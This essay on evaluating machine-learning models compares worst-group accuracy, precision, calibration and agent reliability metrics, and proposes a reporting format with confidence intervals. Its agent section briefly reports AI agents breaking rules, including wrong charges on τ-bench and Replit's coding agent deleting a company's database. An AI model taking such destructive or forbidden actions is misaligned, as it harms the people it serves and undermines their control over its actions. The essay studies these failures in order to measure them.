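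Moral philosophers who criticize egalitarianism raise what Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection: if equality is good in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when nobody gains. The objection applies to fairness rules that require equal error rates, but a defender of the minimum can reply that maximin doesn't require equality. It permits any gain above the minimum, and lowering the other scores can't raise the minimum.

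The reply is sound, but maximin doesn't count those gains either. It ranks C equal to the model that scores 66 everywhere. It also ranks D above C, although D is 15 points less accurate in each of four environments and 2 points more accurate in the fifth. Users in the fifth environment benefit, so this isn't levelling down in Parfit's sense, but users in the other four have much the same complaint.

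Levelling down can be useful when equal risks across the training environments are evidence of how a model will perform in unseen ones. Eastwood and colleagues' method forces these risks to be equal as $\alpha$ approaches 1. In the coloured-digit example, switching from the colour model to the shape model lowers accuracy in both training environments, so DRO would keep the colour model. But only the shape model keeps its accuracy when the link between colour and label reverses.

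### Precision and calibration

When testers divide groups by label, as in Waterbirds, a group's accuracy is its recall, such as the share of real waterbirds on land that the model labels "waterbird". It doesn't show precision, the share of images the model labels "waterbird" that really are waterbirds. A model can raise one by lowering the other. For example, if a hospital lowers the threshold at which its model reports a disease, the model can detect more of the patients who have the disease but also wrongly report it in more healthy patients.

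| | Sick patients found | Healthy patients flagged | Lowest group accuracy (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 30 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 60 | 61 |
| Low threshold | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 90 | 32 |

The minimum rises by 30 points, but two thirds of the patients whom the model now flags are healthy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, looked for this pattern in more than 10,000 models, trained with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. On the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, and the relation was nearly linear. Worst-group accuracy rose with accuracy on a test set with balanced groups, so the conflict doesn't affect every measure. The correlation is good evidence that existing methods often raise one while lowering the other, but it doesn't prove that the trade-off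 is unavoidable, though Yang and colleagues call it fundamental. A model that separated sick from healthy patients better could improve both figures in the table above.

The minimum also leaves out the cause of a low score. Yang and colleagues distinguish groups that suffer from a spurious correlation, groups with a rare label, groups with a rare attribute, and groups whose attribute never appeared in training. Retraining the last layer on balanced data helped a great deal with spurious correlations and rare labels, but it did nothing for rare attributes and slightly hurt accuracy for unseen ones. A developer who knows only that the minimum is 60 per cent can't tell whether this retraining is likely to help.

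Testers without group labels can still report the lowest accuracy on any one class. When Yang and colleagues used this figure to decide when to stop training, worst-group accuracy on six datasets averaged 1.8 points below the best that any stopping point would have given. When they used overall accuracy instead, the average gap was 15 points.

Models with the same minimum can also differ in calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose two models each read 70 of 100 scans correctly at their worst hospital. The first reports 99 per cent confidence on every scan. The second reports 90 per cent on 50 scans and reads 45 of them correctly, then reports 50 per cent on the other 50 and reads 25 correctly. Doctors using the second model can accept the 90 per cent readings and check the rest themselves. The first model's confidence is the same on every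 scan, so it does not help them find the 30 wrong readings.

### How agents fail

Accuracy weights every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. The harm varies most for agents, which can delete files or spend money. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

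Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their alternative from industries where failures can kill people. American aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, and the aviation target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Rabanser and colleagues also give a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 for the strictest level of an international standard on safety-related electronics. They derive four dimensions of reliability from such rules and measure them with twelve metrics.

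| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change, and when users reword the request |
| Predictability | Calibration; higher confidence on successes than on failures; a combined score for both |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule; severity when the agent breaks one |

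The metric for consistent outcomes measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, which accuracy does not show. If an agent succeeds on a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs at a task, its score for that task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. An agent that always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40 scores 1. An agent that succeeds on three runs out of five at every task has the same accuracy, 60 per cent, but scores 0.04. A user can learn to avoid the 40 tasks that the first agent fails. But an agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the metric is useful only beside accuracy.

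Each robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Multiplying ordinary accuracy by the lowest of the three scores gives the agent's worst-case accuracy over the ordinary and changed conditions. Readers can therefore calculate the minimum from the profile, though Rabanser and colleagues average the three scores instead of highlighting the lowest.

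They tested agents on GAIA, 165 tasks that involve browsing and handling files, and on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted every task five times, and further runs added reworded requests, tool failures and changed formats. An earlier version of the paper covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the conference version covers 15, released over 24 months.

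Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but rewording a request still hurt the performance of many. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary by the same project, reports that calibration improved but the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures got worse in some cases. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

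Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score. They argue that an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent shouldn't get a high safety score. But their own formula gives this agent 0.99, because it multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, which is at most 1, and subtracts the result from 1. Reporting safety separately helps, but readers also need the number of severe violations and a description of each.

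The number of runs limits what such tests can show about rare disasters. If an agent caused no severe violation in 130 runs (five attempts at each of 26 tasks), its true rate of severe violations could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, even if the runs were independent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 independent runs without a severe violation.

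Rabanser and colleagues also match their metrics to real incidents, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database. They conclude that testing could have revealed each weakness in advance, but they made the match after the incidents, when it was clear which rule to test. The reliability an agent needs depends on who checks its work. The Princeton summary suggests that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose output a person reviews, but that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably is unacceptable for running customer service alone.

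### A reporting format

If each hospital provided 200 scans, a supplier could report the results for models A and B as follows. The brackets show approximate confidence intervals, wide enough that all five of a model's intervals should contain the true accuracies in about 95 per cent of tests.

| | Scans | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 200 | 97 (92–99) | 89 (82–93) |
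| Hospital 2 | 200 | 96 (91–98) | 88 (81–93) |
| Hospital 3 | 200 | 95 (89–98) | 88 (81–93) |
| Hospital 4 | 200 | 94 (88–97) | 86 (79–91) |
| Hospital 5 | 200 | 68 (59–76) | 84 (76–90) |
| Mean | 1,000 | 90 | 87 |
| Minimum | | 68 | 84 |

A buyer can use this table to reweight the hospitals by number of patients, calculate regret between the two models, or drop a hospital that doesn't resemble her own. The table also gives the uncertainty in each score. B's minimum of 84 per cent, at hospital 5, is above the standard of 80, but the interval shows that its true accuracy there could be as low as 76, so the inspector should ask for more scans before approving it.

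With a few thousand environments, the table would be too long, and a chart of the whole distribution could replace it, with the mean, the 10th percentile and the minimum marked. A medical report should give separate tables for sick and healthy patients. Reports on agents need more detail about the test because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out, rankings can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the computing set-up and the judge that grades the results.

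The supplier should also state whether it drew the five hospitals at random or relied on volunteers, and how many it approached. The buyer also needs to know whether any of the five contributed training data, when they took the scans, and whether the supplier adjusted the model at each site or picked it from several candidates after seeing these scores.
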